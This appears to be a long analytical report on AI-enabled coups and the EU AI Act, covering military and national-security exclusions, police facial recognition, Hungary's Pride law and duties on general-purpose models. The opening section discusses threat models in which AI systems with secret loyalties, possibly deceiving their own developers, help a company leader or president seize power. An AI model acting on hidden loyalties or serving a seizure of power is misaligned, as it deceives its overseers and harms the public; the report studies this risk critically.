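Armed forces may adopt AI too slowly or carefully for the scenario to happen soon. Even ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil almost two months after the early-July launch OpenAI had promised, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). Forethought expects militaries to test autonomous weapons carefully, but thinks a war or competition with a rival could make them rush.

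Some evidence suggests that military caution about AI is already inconsistent. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but the answers make it harder to rely on military caution.

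People would also still control many weapons and supply lines. Davidson points out that a real military would use hundreds of specialised AI systems to run different kinds of equipment, and that contractors might notice flaws in the designs. This would make it very difficult for a company to gain control by stealth. It would hinder a president less, because he could openly order the armed forces to buy systems that obeyed him.

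Forethought replies that plotters may need only a small part of the armed forces, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions. That is a good answer for the first few hours of a coup, but keeping power is harder. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power after widespread public dissatisfaction. He thinks AI could eventually replace people who refused to cooperate with a new regime, but this would require automating work across much of the economy, which is much harder than automating a few military units.

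Rival agencies, military services and companies might use their own AI to stop a coup. Davidson accepts that this could help, and suggests letting one company's AI control a robot and another company's AI shut the robot down. But outsiders could not simply put their own software on the military's robots, and their AI would have no legal authority to act for a government department. Outsiders might also have weaker models.

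The Pentagon already has several AI suppliers, which makes it harder for one company to compromise all of its AI systems. Having several suppliers offers less protection against a government that demands obedience from all of them. According to Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, the department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company restricted the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A government can use its buying power to favour suppliers that accept its terms.

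Unreliable AI might also deter plotters. Filan argues that a company leader who can train a model to hide its loyalty should worry that the model is also deceiving him. Davidson thinks the company might have better tests than outside auditors and feel confident enough to proceed. But he concedes that plotters would probably have to spread their AI through the armed forces faster than they otherwise would, and that fear of losing control could make them hesitate. That fear might deter careful plotters, but it can't be relied on to stop overconfident ones.

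AI could also help defenders by finding security flaws and testing models for secret loyalties. Forethought agrees that detection may improve, but warns that auditors could fall behind if they have weaker AI or cannot inspect the model and its training data. These defences would work better against hacking and secret loyalties than against a president who openly makes government AI obey him. Exposing his plan would not stop it unless courts, lawmakers or officials could still block it.

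Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, a number he calls "very made up". He assumes that two uncertain steps each have a 40 per cent chance, multiplies them to get 16 per cent, and then settles on roughly 10. He adds that the figure should perhaps be higher, because either a company leader or a president might attempt a coup. He has no data for either step, so the estimate mainly shows how seriously he takes the risk.

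## What does Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exclude?

The AI Act's military and national-security exclusion, Article 2(3), depends on a system's purpose, not on who uses it. The exclusion can therefore cover a private company's system, and the Act can still apply to systems that an army uses for other purposes.

### The three subparagraphs

Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, has three subparagraphs. The first concerns the division of power between the EU and its member states. The Act does not apply to areas outside EU law, and it does not affect member states' competences (legal powers) concerning national security, whichever body a state entrusts with the work. The subparagraph does not mention armies or particular products. A government could rely on it to resist any duty in the Act that interfered with how its intelligence agencies protect the country.

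The second subparagraph excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for the military, defence or national security. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain these three stages. A company places a system on the market when it first supplies it commercially in the EU, as a physical product or over the internet. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, including when an agency builds a system for itself. Use covers everything after that.

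Because of the words "where and in so far", the Act can cover one office's use of a piece of software but not another's. The exclusion applies "with or without modification", so if an army uses an ordinary commercial product unchanged for defence, its own use is outside the Act even if the manufacturer did not intend the product for military use. The subparagraph mentions AI systems but not the AI models inside them. It also does not mention member states, so American forces stationed in Germany could apparently rely on it as much as the German army.

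The third subparagraph excludes AI systems that stay outside the EU market if their output is used in the EU exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The Act normally covers a foreign provider or deployer if someone uses the system's output in the EU, which stops companies from avoiding the rules by running their software elsewhere. For example, an American company might analyse satellite images on its own servers and send the Polish army a list of likely missile sites. The Act would normally cover the company because the list is used in the EU, but the third subparagraph exempts it if the list is used only for those purposes.

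All three subparagraphs apply regardless of the type of entity involved. The Commission's example is a private operator that uses real-time facial recognition to gather intelligence for a national intelligence agency. The operator's use is outside the Act, just as the agency's own use would be. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) quotes a lawyer from the conservative EPP group in the European Parliament who feared that this wording could even let France buy satellite surveillance from the Chinese government.

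The Act does not define military, defence or national-security purposes. While the Act was still a draft, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society group, pointed out that the EU treaties do not define "military purposes" either. ECNL's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* asks whether an army's use of facial recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission would have a military purpose. The final text treats humanitarian purposes as civilian, but it remains unclear whether peacekeeping counts as military.

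### Systems with more than one purpose

Recital 24 covers how to treat mixed and changing uses. Recitals are the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. They guide courts in interpreting the articles but do not bind courts as the articles do. The table applies recital 24 to four situations.

| Situation | Does the Act apply to the supplier? | Does the Act apply to the user? |
|---|---|---|
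| A company sells a targeting system only to defence ministries | No | No |
| A company sells facial recognition to the police and to an intelligence agency | Yes | Yes for the police; no for the agency's national-security work |
| An army uses a civilian logistics program to supply its troops | Yes, as a civilian product | No |
| The police borrow an army's surveillance system to find a suspect | Not because of the original military sale | Yes, and the police must ensure that the system complies |

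A company that wants both police and intelligence customers must therefore either comply with the Act or build a separate version for intelligence work. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou suggests in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that a separate version might not be profitable, so the exclusion may matter less in practice than on paper. That is plausible for facial recognition, which many police forces buy, but less so for armed drones, which have few civilian customers.

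The rule on borrowed systems can be hard to comply with because the army's supplier may never have produced the technical documentation that the Act requires, and the Commission expects the new user to verify compliance before using the system. A government that wanted to quickly turn a military surveillance system on protesters would first have to complete this check. It might instead claim that the protests threatened national security and that no check was therefore necessary.

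### How national security entered the text

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had a much narrower exclusion, which covered AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" and did not mention national security. The Commission also linked it to the EU's common foreign and security policy, so an intelligence agency monitoring people in its own country would have struggled to rely on it.

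Member governments, which negotiate EU laws through the Council of the European Union, soon widened the exclusion. Slovenia held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2021, and its draft added national security on the ground that the treaties leave it to the member states.

France then pressed to keep the addition. According to leaked minutes that Maggiore and her colleagues obtained, the French representative told other ambassadors on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting.

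The ambassadors unanimously approved a compromise text that day. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) contains this text, which went well beyond Slovenia's version by adding defence, private entities, modified systems and output from abroad, and by dropping the word "exclusively". The compromise text's recital on the exclusion is almost identical to the final recital 24.

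The European Parliament's negotiators resisted. One person involved on the Parliament's side told Maggiore and colleagues that the battle was among the toughest and that "we lost it". The loss was partial, because the final article restored the word "exclusively". Without it, a company selling a product to both soldiers and police could have argued more strongly that the product was entirely outside the Act, although the Council's recital already supported the opposite reading.

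### The case for the exclusion

Defenders of the exclusion can start from Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which requires the EU to respect its members' essential state functions and makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The AI Act is also based mainly on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, and on a narrower power over personal data. Those powers are an awkward legal basis for rules on how an army chooses its weapons, and a government could have asked the Court of Justice to annul such rules.

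Legislators also considered international law a better framework for war. A conformity assessment is meant to show that a product will not endanger people's health and safety, which makes little sense for a missile because it is designed to cause harm. The law of armed conflict instead requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and prohibits attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

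But an army that surrounds its own parliament is not usually fighting an armed conflict, so the law of war may not apply to it, though human rights law still would. The justification is therefore much weaker for a seizure of power than for ordinary defence. Recital 24 also relies on international law only for military and defence purposes. For national security, it relies on national rules, which the government under suspicion may administer or be able to change.

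Secrecy is another reason for the exclusion. Providers of high-risk systems must keep detailed documentation for regulators and usually register their systems in an EU database. An enemy could learn from these records which AI systems an army uses and where they fail, and spies could learn how to avoid the systems that intelligence agencies use to find them.

Finally, armed forces may need to adapt quickly. If the enemy starts jamming a drone's signal, a soldier cannot wait months for an assessor to approve new software. Legislators gave weight to such needs in recital 24, which refers to the nature and "operational needs" of national-security work.

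These are good reasons for treating armies differently, but not for exempting them from every duty under the Act. Police also have secrets and emergencies, and the Act adjusts its rules for both. Law-enforcement bodies register certain systems in a non-public section of the database, and an authority can, for exceptional reasons of public security, let someone use a high-risk system before its conformity assessment. Legislators could have written similar rules for defence, with security-cleared inspectors.

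Some defenders of the exclusion think it will make little difference because other laws still apply. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer and critic of governments' use of algorithms, told Maggiore and her colleagues that an exclusion does not make a practice lawful, since national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches legal and ethical issues of AI in Brussels, replied that oversight usually begins only after a violation. The AI Act's risk-management duties are meant to apply before one occurs. A constitutional court's judgment may come too late if the violation helps a president stay in power.

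### National security in the Court of Justice

Critics argue that governments have claimed more freedom under Article 4(2) than the Court of Justice allows. On 6 October 2020, the Court decided two sets of cases about laws that required telephone and internet companies to help security agencies.

*Privacy International* concerned British agencies that obtained communications data in bulk from telecoms companies. The British government argued that EU law did not apply because the agencies were protecting national security. The EU Court of Justice held that a state may decide how to protect its security, but does not escape EU law merely by citing national security. EU law covered how the companies handled their customers' data, including passing it to the agencies, and did not allow them to pass it on indiscriminately.

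In *La Quadrature du Net*, which concerned French and Belgian rules, the Court applied the same principle to laws that made companies store their customers' data. It still allowed a state facing a serious and genuine threat to national security, present or foreseeable, to order companies to keep everyone's data for a limited time, subject to review by a court or an independent body. The Court also recognised that these EU rules do not apply when a state's agencies intercept communications directly and impose no duties on the companies.

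Vogiatzoglou reads the judgment as limiting the national-security exception to purely governmental activity. The exclusion in Article 2(3) also covers private companies, so she argues that it conflicts with the Court's case law, which ranks above an ordinary regulation because it interprets the treaties. She adds that governments first proposed almost the same wording in 2021, in response to the Court's rulings, for a new electronic privacy law that never passed.

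The Court might still distinguish the AI Act from the earlier cases. Those cases concerned a directive that regulated telephone and internet companies, and the Court found that the directive's exclusion for state security did not cover duties imposed on those companies. EU legislators wrote Article 2(3) after the rulings and expressly extended its exclusion to private entities. The Court had decided that a government cannot escape an EU law just by invoking national security, but not that EU legislators must regulate every private company that works on national security.

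For this reason, the Court seems more likely to interpret the exclusion narrowly than to strike it down. It already requires security exceptions to be interpreted strictly, and its definition of national security could restrain governments. The definition covers protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including by preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional or political structures, with terrorism as the standard example. It does not cover administering justice or road safety.

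A self-coup attacks constitutional structures, so an AI system that helped a president close parliament would not serve national security as the Court understands it, even if the president said it did. This argument is useful after the event, but a supplier must work out at the time of sale whether the Act applies. If the army bought its robots for defence, the supplier would have had no duties under the rules on AI systems, and a later court ruling would not add the missing safeguards. The Court's definition also covers only national security, and there is no equivalent for military purposes.

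EU data-protection law also excludes national security, but it offers some further protection because the Court's distinction between state agencies and private companies still applies. If an intelligence agency's AI relies on personal data that an internet company collected, Verfassungsblog concludes that data-protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights can apply even where the AI Act does not. A court could then consider whether the agency should have had the data. These laws would offer less protection against armed drones used to block the gates of a parliament, because the drones might not need personal data.

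ECNL argued that agencies could meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and still decide their own security policy, because the requirements mostly concern accuracy, security and reliability. Without these requirements, an agency might rely on faulty software when deciding whom to watch. ECNL also warned that governments could revive systems that the Act bans by using them exclusively for national security. It proposed dropping the general exclusion for national security and limiting the military exclusion to operations under the EU's foreign and security policy.

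### Spyware in Poland, Hungary and Greece

European governments have used secret surveillance against their opponents, sometimes on national-security grounds. These cases involved phone taps and spyware, not necessarily AI systems, but they show how a government might use the exclusion.

The Polish government's use of Pegasus against the opposition campaign manager Krzysztof Brejza shows why the purpose of surveillance can be hard to establish. The agency that bought the spyware investigates corruption, which is normally law enforcement and would not qualify for the AI Act's exclusion. In 2024, after a change of government, Poland's prosecutor general reported that three agencies, including the military counterintelligence service, had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Because agencies with different purposes used the same tool, outsiders could not have told from the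 software alone which cases concerned national security.

In Hungary, journalists reported in 2021 that the phone numbers of reporters, lawyers and an opposition mayor were on a leaked list of possible targets of Pegasus spyware. A senior lawmaker from Fidesz, the governing party, acknowledged that the interior ministry had bought Pegasus. The head of the data-protection authority later said he had found no unlawful surveillance in the cases he examined. Hungarian law lets the justice minister, rather than a judge, authorise surveillance for national security, so a member of the government can decide whether a case counts as national security.

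A government can invoke national security against a political rival. In 2021, Greece's intelligence service cited national security to tap the phone of Nikos Androulakis while he was campaigning to lead the opposition party PASOK. The prime minister later said that the tap had been legal but wrong. Someone had also tried to infect the phone with Predator spyware, which the government denied using. If the intelligence service had instead used an AI system to search Androulakis's messages, it could have claimed that the AI Act did not cover the system, again citing national security without disclosing its reasons.

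A European Parliament inquiry investigated all three countries, but it could not compel governments to release secret files. A regulator enforcing the AI Act would face the same difficulty. To show that a system was not exclusively for national security, the regulator might need documents that the agency could withhold on national-security grounds.

### Similar exclusions elsewhere

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, in 2024. The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national-security interests. Vogiatzoglou finds this hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights has no comparable exclusion.

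The AI convention attaches conditions that Article 2(3) lacks. States that rely on the convention's national-security exclusion must still act consistently with international law, including human-rights law, and respect democratic institutions and processes. A government that used AI to shut down its parliament could hardly meet these conditions. But the convention largely leaves states to judge whether they have met them, and the conditions do not apply to its separate exclusion for defence.

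*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparable exclusions recur across the jurisdictions it covers, which include the EU, Brazil, India, Japan and South Korea. It does not count these exclusions, but mentions them to explain why it leaves out defence and national security, where governments often make rules that they do not publish. An outside researcher who finds no rule on military AI therefore cannot tell whether a secret rule exists or there is none.

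### If Article 2(3) were deleted

*Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) lists the military exclusion among the gaps in the AI Act that leave room for future action. Legislators wrote the rest of the Act with civilian uses in mind, so repealing the exclusion would not bring armed drones and targeting systems under strict rules.

The bans in Article 5 would have the most immediate effect. Military intelligence could no longer build a facial-recognition database by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet. It also could not use people's faces or other biometric data to infer their political opinions, except when sorting lawfully acquired data. The bans on social scoring and seriously harmful manipulation would apply too. A government planning to track or intimidate its opponents might want to do any of these things.

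Other bans in the Act would restrict armed forces less. The ban on real-time facial recognition in public places concerns law enforcement, so it would not stop an army from using the technology for genuine defence. The ban on predicting crime from someone's personality covers criminal offences, not military threats. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) notes that two further bans take effect on 2 December 2026, but these concern intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

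Most high-risk duties depend on Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment, education, biometric identification, border control, law enforcement and attempts to influence elections. Without Article 2(3), an army would have to meet the high-risk rules when it used AI to select recruits or admit students to a military academy. An intelligence agency would have to meet them when it used AI to identify people remotely from camera footage or to influence how people voted. Once the postponed rules apply, they would require human oversight and records of how the system operated.

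Annex III does not mention weapons, target selection or military command. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law covers, but EU machinery law excludes weapons and machines built specially for military or police use. Even if Article 2(3) were repealed, the AI Act would therefore impose few if any high-risk duties on an armed drone. It would not forbid an army from buying a thousand drones that obeyed only the president, or require anyone to assess that risk. The same is true of a system built to hack into a parliament's computers.

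Repealing the exclusion would therefore help most with surveillance and least with automated forces. To cover automated forces, legislators would also have to add military uses to Annex III. The Commission could not do this alone, because it can update the annex only with uses in areas already listed.

Governments would also keep their rights under Article 4(2) of the Treaty, which legislators cannot repeal by amending the AI Act. But they would have to justify an objection in court, as Britain and France did in 2020, instead of pointing to an exclusion in the Act. That would help anyone challenging a government, though slowly. Enforcement would still depend largely on national authorities, and their record gives little reason to expect quick action against an army. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that, a year after the first bans took effect, no authority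 had announced any action to enforce them, even against civilian users.

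## Does the AI Act cover police and interior ministries?

The *EU AI Act* (2024) covers most police work. Article 3(46) defines law enforcement as preventing, investigating and prosecuting crimes and carrying out sentences, and includes protecting public security. An interior ministry that buys AI for its riot police therefore has duties under the Act, unless it can bring the system within the national-security exclusion in Article 2(3). This gives a government that wants to watch its opponents a reason to claim the exclusion.

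### National security and public security

The Court of Justice distinguishes national security from public security by how serious and specific the threat is. In Verfassungsblog's summary, a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while public security concerns the general and permanent risk of tensions and disturbances, even serious ones. On this test, a plot to bomb parliament threatens national security, and a march that might turn violent is a public-security matter.

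The distinction between public security and national security is less clear than this suggests. Under another EU regulation, threats to public security include threats to the functioning of institutions and to the survival of the population, which could easily be national-security threats too.

One agency may also do both kinds of work. France's domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, is part of the interior ministry and can both gather intelligence and conduct criminal investigations. Its staff could use the same program to monitor a suspected extremist and later to collect evidence for a prosecutor, and only the second use would clearly fall under the Act. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (Constantino and van der Linden, 2025) points out that "national security" has no uniform meaning and can include the work of police intelligence units as well as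 secret services. A minister might therefore move surveillance of the opposition from an ordinary police department to an intelligence unit and claim that the Act no longer applied. The claim should fail because the surveillance would still have the same purpose, but someone would have to challenge it.

In practice, the supplier and the agency are the first to decide whether the Act covers a system. The supplier decides what purpose to sell it for, and the agency decides what to use it for. Neither needs permission to rely on the exclusion in Article 2(3), and the Act does not require them to tell a regulator when they do.

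Anyone who suspects a breach can complain under Article 85 to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks AI systems. A person affected may also be able to sue in a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice, and the European Commission can bring a case against the state. But people rarely know that an intelligence unit is watching them. Karolina Iwanska of ECNL also warns in Qubit's *A Tisza-kormány feladata lenne az arcfelismerő rendszerekről szóló törvény eltörlése* (2026) that only national oversight bodies could check a government's claim of national security.

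### The ban on live facial recognition

Article 5(1)(h) bans the use of "real-time remote biometric identification" for law enforcement in public places. This mostly means cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a database. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and has three exceptions. Police may use the technology where it is strictly necessary to:

- find missing people or particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
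- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locate or identify someone suspected of a serious crime listed in Annex II, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

A state must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions (Article 5(5)). Italy did so in 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, its decree allows live facial recognition only for preventing specific threats and finding missing people. The decree also requires police to create a separate database for each event and later delete it.

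Police may use live recognition only to confirm the identity of a particular person they are looking for, and must first assess the effect on fundamental rights (Article 5(2)). They also need approval from a judge or an independent authority (Article 5(3)), and must notify the market surveillance and data-protection authorities of each use (Article 5(4)).

In an emergency, police can start scanning without approval if they request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop and delete the data. In a self-coup, the refusal may come too late. President Yoon's martial law in South Korea lasted about six hours. In a similar crisis, police could claim an imminent threat to life, scan the crowd outside parliament and finish before they had to ask a judge.

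The list of serious crimes also leaves some room for abuse. It includes murder and terrorism, which would be hard to allege against a peaceful protester, but also sabotage, which a government could more plausibly allege against people who block a railway. Because Article 5(1)(h) bans only the use of live recognition, a ministry can buy and install the cameras and software well before it has a lawful reason to switch them on.

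### High-risk duties

For most other police AI, the Act sets conditions instead of a ban. Annex III classes remote biometric identification, including facial recognition on recorded footage, as high-risk (point 1). It also lists several kinds of police software (point 6), such as systems that assess evidence, estimate whether someone will offend, or profile people during an investigation. A program that predicts where a protest will form, without assessing individuals, does not obviously fall within either point.

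Under Article 26(10), police who use retrospective facial recognition to search for a suspect or convicted person must get approval from a judge or another authority within 48 hours. They may not search footage indiscriminately, with no link to a crime, a threatened crime or a missing person. But they do not need approval for the initial identification of a suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. If attending a march were a crime, police might argue that this exemption let them identify marchers from video without approval.

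Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to override or stop it. For remote biometric identification, two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national lawmakers can exempt police from this rule if they consider it disproportionate. Human oversight should catch some false matches, but it is less likely to stop an abusive order, because the checkers usually answer to the commander who gave it.

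Under Article 27, police must also carry out the fundamental-rights assessment before first using most high-risk systems. They write it themselves and do not need the market surveillance authority's approval.

Article 74(8) requires states to appoint a data-protection regulator, or a body with equivalent independence, as the authority for police systems. This authority has more power once it starts an investigation. It can demand documents and, in some circumstances, source code, and under Article 79 it can order a non-compliant system off the market. Each state decides whether the authority can fine the police (Article 99(8)).

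### Secrecy, urgency and delay

Police helped soften these rules. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* describes secret lobbying by the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers. According to an internal document, the group brought about "important changes" to the Council's position, including on whether police must publish the AI systems they use.

Under Article 49(4), police register their high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Article 78(3) requires regulators to consult the police before disclosing confidential information about these systems if disclosure could endanger security. When police build a system themselves, the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only regulators' staff with security clearance may see it.

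In an urgent case, Article 46(2) lets police start using a high-risk system before its conformity assessment and without prior permission, provided they apply for permission during or after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system immediately and discard the results. Article 6(3) also lets a supplier decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. This exception does not apply if the system profiles people.

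Police do not have to follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes this postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. Police may have even longer for systems they already use by then, because Article 111(2) gives public authorities until August 2030 to comply unless a system's design changes significantly.

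### Hungary's Pride law

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament took a week to pass a Fidesz government bill that let police use facial recognition on people at banned Pride marches. The bill changed the laws on assemblies, facial recognition and infractions (offences less serious than crimes).

Police could now ban events that showed homosexuality or gender transition to minors, according to eucrim's *Hungary*. Anyone who attended a banned event risked a fine of up to €500, and 24.hu's *A Pride-ot betiltó jogszabályok visszavonását kérik Magyar Péter kormányától* (2026) notes that people had to pay the fine even if they challenged it. Organisers faced up to a year in prison.

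The law also let police use facial recognition for any infraction. Hungary had introduced its central system in 2016 for use against terrorists and international criminals. According to Qubit, the system uses photographs from identity cards, driving licences and passports, so it can already search for most Hungarians.

Critics argue that this breaches Article 5 because attending a march fits none of its three exceptions. AlgorithmWatch, a digital-rights group, makes the same argument about prosecuting minor offences in general. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Euronews (2025) that police could not use biometric cameras to identify peaceful protesters unless the protesters were linked to serious crimes.

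The government could best reply that its police identify people only afterwards. According to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*, a Commission spokesperson said that legality would depend on whether the police used real-time or retrospective recognition. If officers filmed a march and searched the footage a week later, the ban would not apply, and the restrictions in Article 26(10) are not yet in force.

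Police could not avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, because Article 3(42) counts short delays as real time. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place. ECNL, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee and two other groups examined the Hungarian system and concluded that police could use it in real time. If they are right, Hungarian law allows something the Act bans, but their analysis does not show that police did it.

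A government could also argue that the ban does not apply when police look for infractions, because infractions are not crimes and looking for them is not "law enforcement". ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* rejects the claim that Hungary can avoid EU law by calling attendance an infraction. ECNL has the better argument, because the Act's definition of law enforcement includes protecting public security, which is normally why police control crowds. A national-security claim would be even harder to defend, because a Pride march hardly threatens to destabilise the state.

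Well over 200,000 people marched in Budapest Pride on 28 June 2025 despite the police ban, according to 444's *Tavaly örömünnep lett a Pride* (2026). Police brought no proceedings against participants, but Máté Szabó of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union argues that the cameras had already made people aware that they might be identified later. Facial recognition can therefore discourage protest even if the government never uses it in a way that a court could review.

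The ban in Article 5 already applied that day, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum, it could not be enforced until 2 August, five weeks later. Police then banned a march planned for 4 October in Pécs. ECNL and other groups asked the Commission to open infringement proceedings, the procedure for taking a member state to court. The Commission had said it would examine the law, but by late 2026 it had not publicly opened a case over the facial-recognition rules.

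The courts have dealt mainly with the restrictions on LGBTQ content and assemblies. Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, upheld the police bans, and 444's *Civil szervezetek a Pride-ot betiltó törvény eltörlését kérik a kormánytól* (2026) reports that civil-society groups sharply criticised it for doing so. In April 2026, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 content restrictions on which the bans relied violated EU law. Prosecutors have since dropped charges against Budapest's mayor and the organiser of Pécs Pride, according to Népszava's *A Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő jogszabályok visszavonását kérik civil szervezetek a kormánytól*. Several groups have also challenged the assembly law at the European Court of Human Rights. No court is known to have decided whether the facial-recognition rules breach the AI Act.

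Voters ended 16 years of Fidesz rule that same April. Police allowed the next Budapest Pride in June, although the assembly law had not changed. The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, said he saw no need to amend the law. Parliament repealed the content restrictions on 13 October, as The Journal's *Hungary has finally ditched an anti-LGBTQ+ law that's caused controversy for years* reports. But the facial-recognition law was still in force in September, more than a year after the march it was meant to deter, and a future government could use it against other protests.

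### Which duties could stop the police?

The ban on live facial recognition is the rule that could obstruct a government most, because it already applies and police cannot satisfy it by filling in forms. It also takes precedence over national law because it is part of an EU regulation, so a protester could ask a Hungarian court to disregard the 2025 law. A government can avoid the ban by searching footage later, but that would not help police arrest opposition leaders during a march.

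From December 2027, Article 26(10) should also make later searches harder, at least when police want to identify a whole crowd over an infraction. A government might respond that "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law, which can include some offences that national law treats as minor. A government with a parliamentary majority could also make attending the gathering a crime. In *Data protection, privacy and new technologies* (2026), the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency calls for explicit limits on identifying people at peaceful assemblies, which would address the problem more directly.

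Judicial approval and market surveillance could also stop an operation, but only if judges and regulators are willing to oppose the government. These checks are most useful early, before a government has filled the courts and regulatory agencies with allies. Even then, the provisions for urgent use may let police finish the operation before anyone can intervene.

The impact assessment, the non-public register and the reports to regulators mostly document what police do. A police chief could admit in an assessment that a system threatened freedom of assembly and still use it. If such records survive, they could help a later government or court hold him to account. Hungarian police generally delete footage of their encounters with the public after 30 days, which is also the deadline for complaints. One complainant found that the footage had already gone. Portfolio's *Változás jöhet a rendőrségi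 eljárásoknál* (2026) reports that the new government wants to keep such footage for 60 days. Article 26(6) of the AI Act will require police to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but an entrenched government may stay in power for years.

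## Do the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models reach military use?

The military exclusion in Article 2(3) covers AI systems but does not mention the AI models inside them. A company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU may therefore have to keep assessing and reducing the model's systemic risks even when a defence ministry builds a system with it. No court appears to have ruled on this.

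### Systems and models in Article 2(3)

The rest of Article 2 suggests that legislators left models out of the military exclusion on purpose. In the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the exclusions for scientific research and for testing and development before release both cover "AI systems or AI models". The Council's 2022 draft mentioned only systems in its research exclusions, because it did not yet have separate rules for models. When legislators added those rules, they added models to the research exclusions but not to the military one.

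Recital 97 also supports this interpretation, since it states that the rules for general-purpose models should still apply when a model is part of an AI system. On this reading, the army's targeting system is outside the Act, but the company that developed the underlying model keeps its duties under Article 53 (documentation, copyright and a summary of training content). If the model has systemic risk, the company also keeps its Article 55 duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

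A government could reply by citing the first subparagraph of Article 2(3), which prevents the whole Act, including its rules on models as well as those on systems, from affecting member states' competences concerning national security. If the AI Office ordered a developer to withdraw a model that an intelligence agency relied on, the agency's government could plausibly argue that the order affected those competences.

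Recital 24 also supports the government's side, though less directly. It mentions only systems, but it would be odd to leave a targeting system to international law and then regulate its most important component through the supplier.

The developer's duties probably still apply in most cases, despite these objections. In the 2020 surveillance cases, the Court of Justice held that EU law could cover duties on telecoms companies even when security agencies wanted the data. A duty to test a model also falls on a company. The first subparagraph would be a weaker defence against the rules as a whole than against a particular demand that exposed or disabled a security capability. It also protects only member states, so the Pentagon could not rely on it.

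The European Commission's main guidance on these rules, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), explains at length who counts as a provider and when a model is on the market, but does not mention military use or Article 2(3). The guidelines are also not binding, since only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively. Developers can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55, but the Code cannot change which models those articles cover, so it cannot settle whether they reach military use. Even where the duties do apply, it is unclear whether the definition of systemic risk includes a seizure of power.

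### A public model under an ordinary contract

The case for applying the duties is strongest when an army buys access to the same model that the developer sells to banks and hospitals, because the model is already on the EU market and remains there after the sale to the army. Recital 24 applies the same logic to systems sold for both military and civilian purposes.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation for companies that build on a model includes the model's intended tasks and acceptable-use policies. A defence contractor would therefore learn which uses the developer considers acceptable, but the Act would not require the army to follow those policies.

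The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will, which may be before training ends. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life. These duties still apply if the developer releases the weights openly, although an army could then download the model without the developer knowing.

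A developer that hosts the model itself would have the model's test results, security records and perhaps logs of the army's requests. The AI Office could use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 to obtain these records, test the model or order a recall. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office could do most of this without asking about the army. For example, it could test whether the public model helps people hack government networks, and demand better safeguards for every customer. It could probably also ask how the developer monitors government customers in general. A demand to see the army's actual requests would be much easier to resist, since those might reveal military plans and national secrecy law might forbid the developer to hand them over.

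### A version for one defence customer

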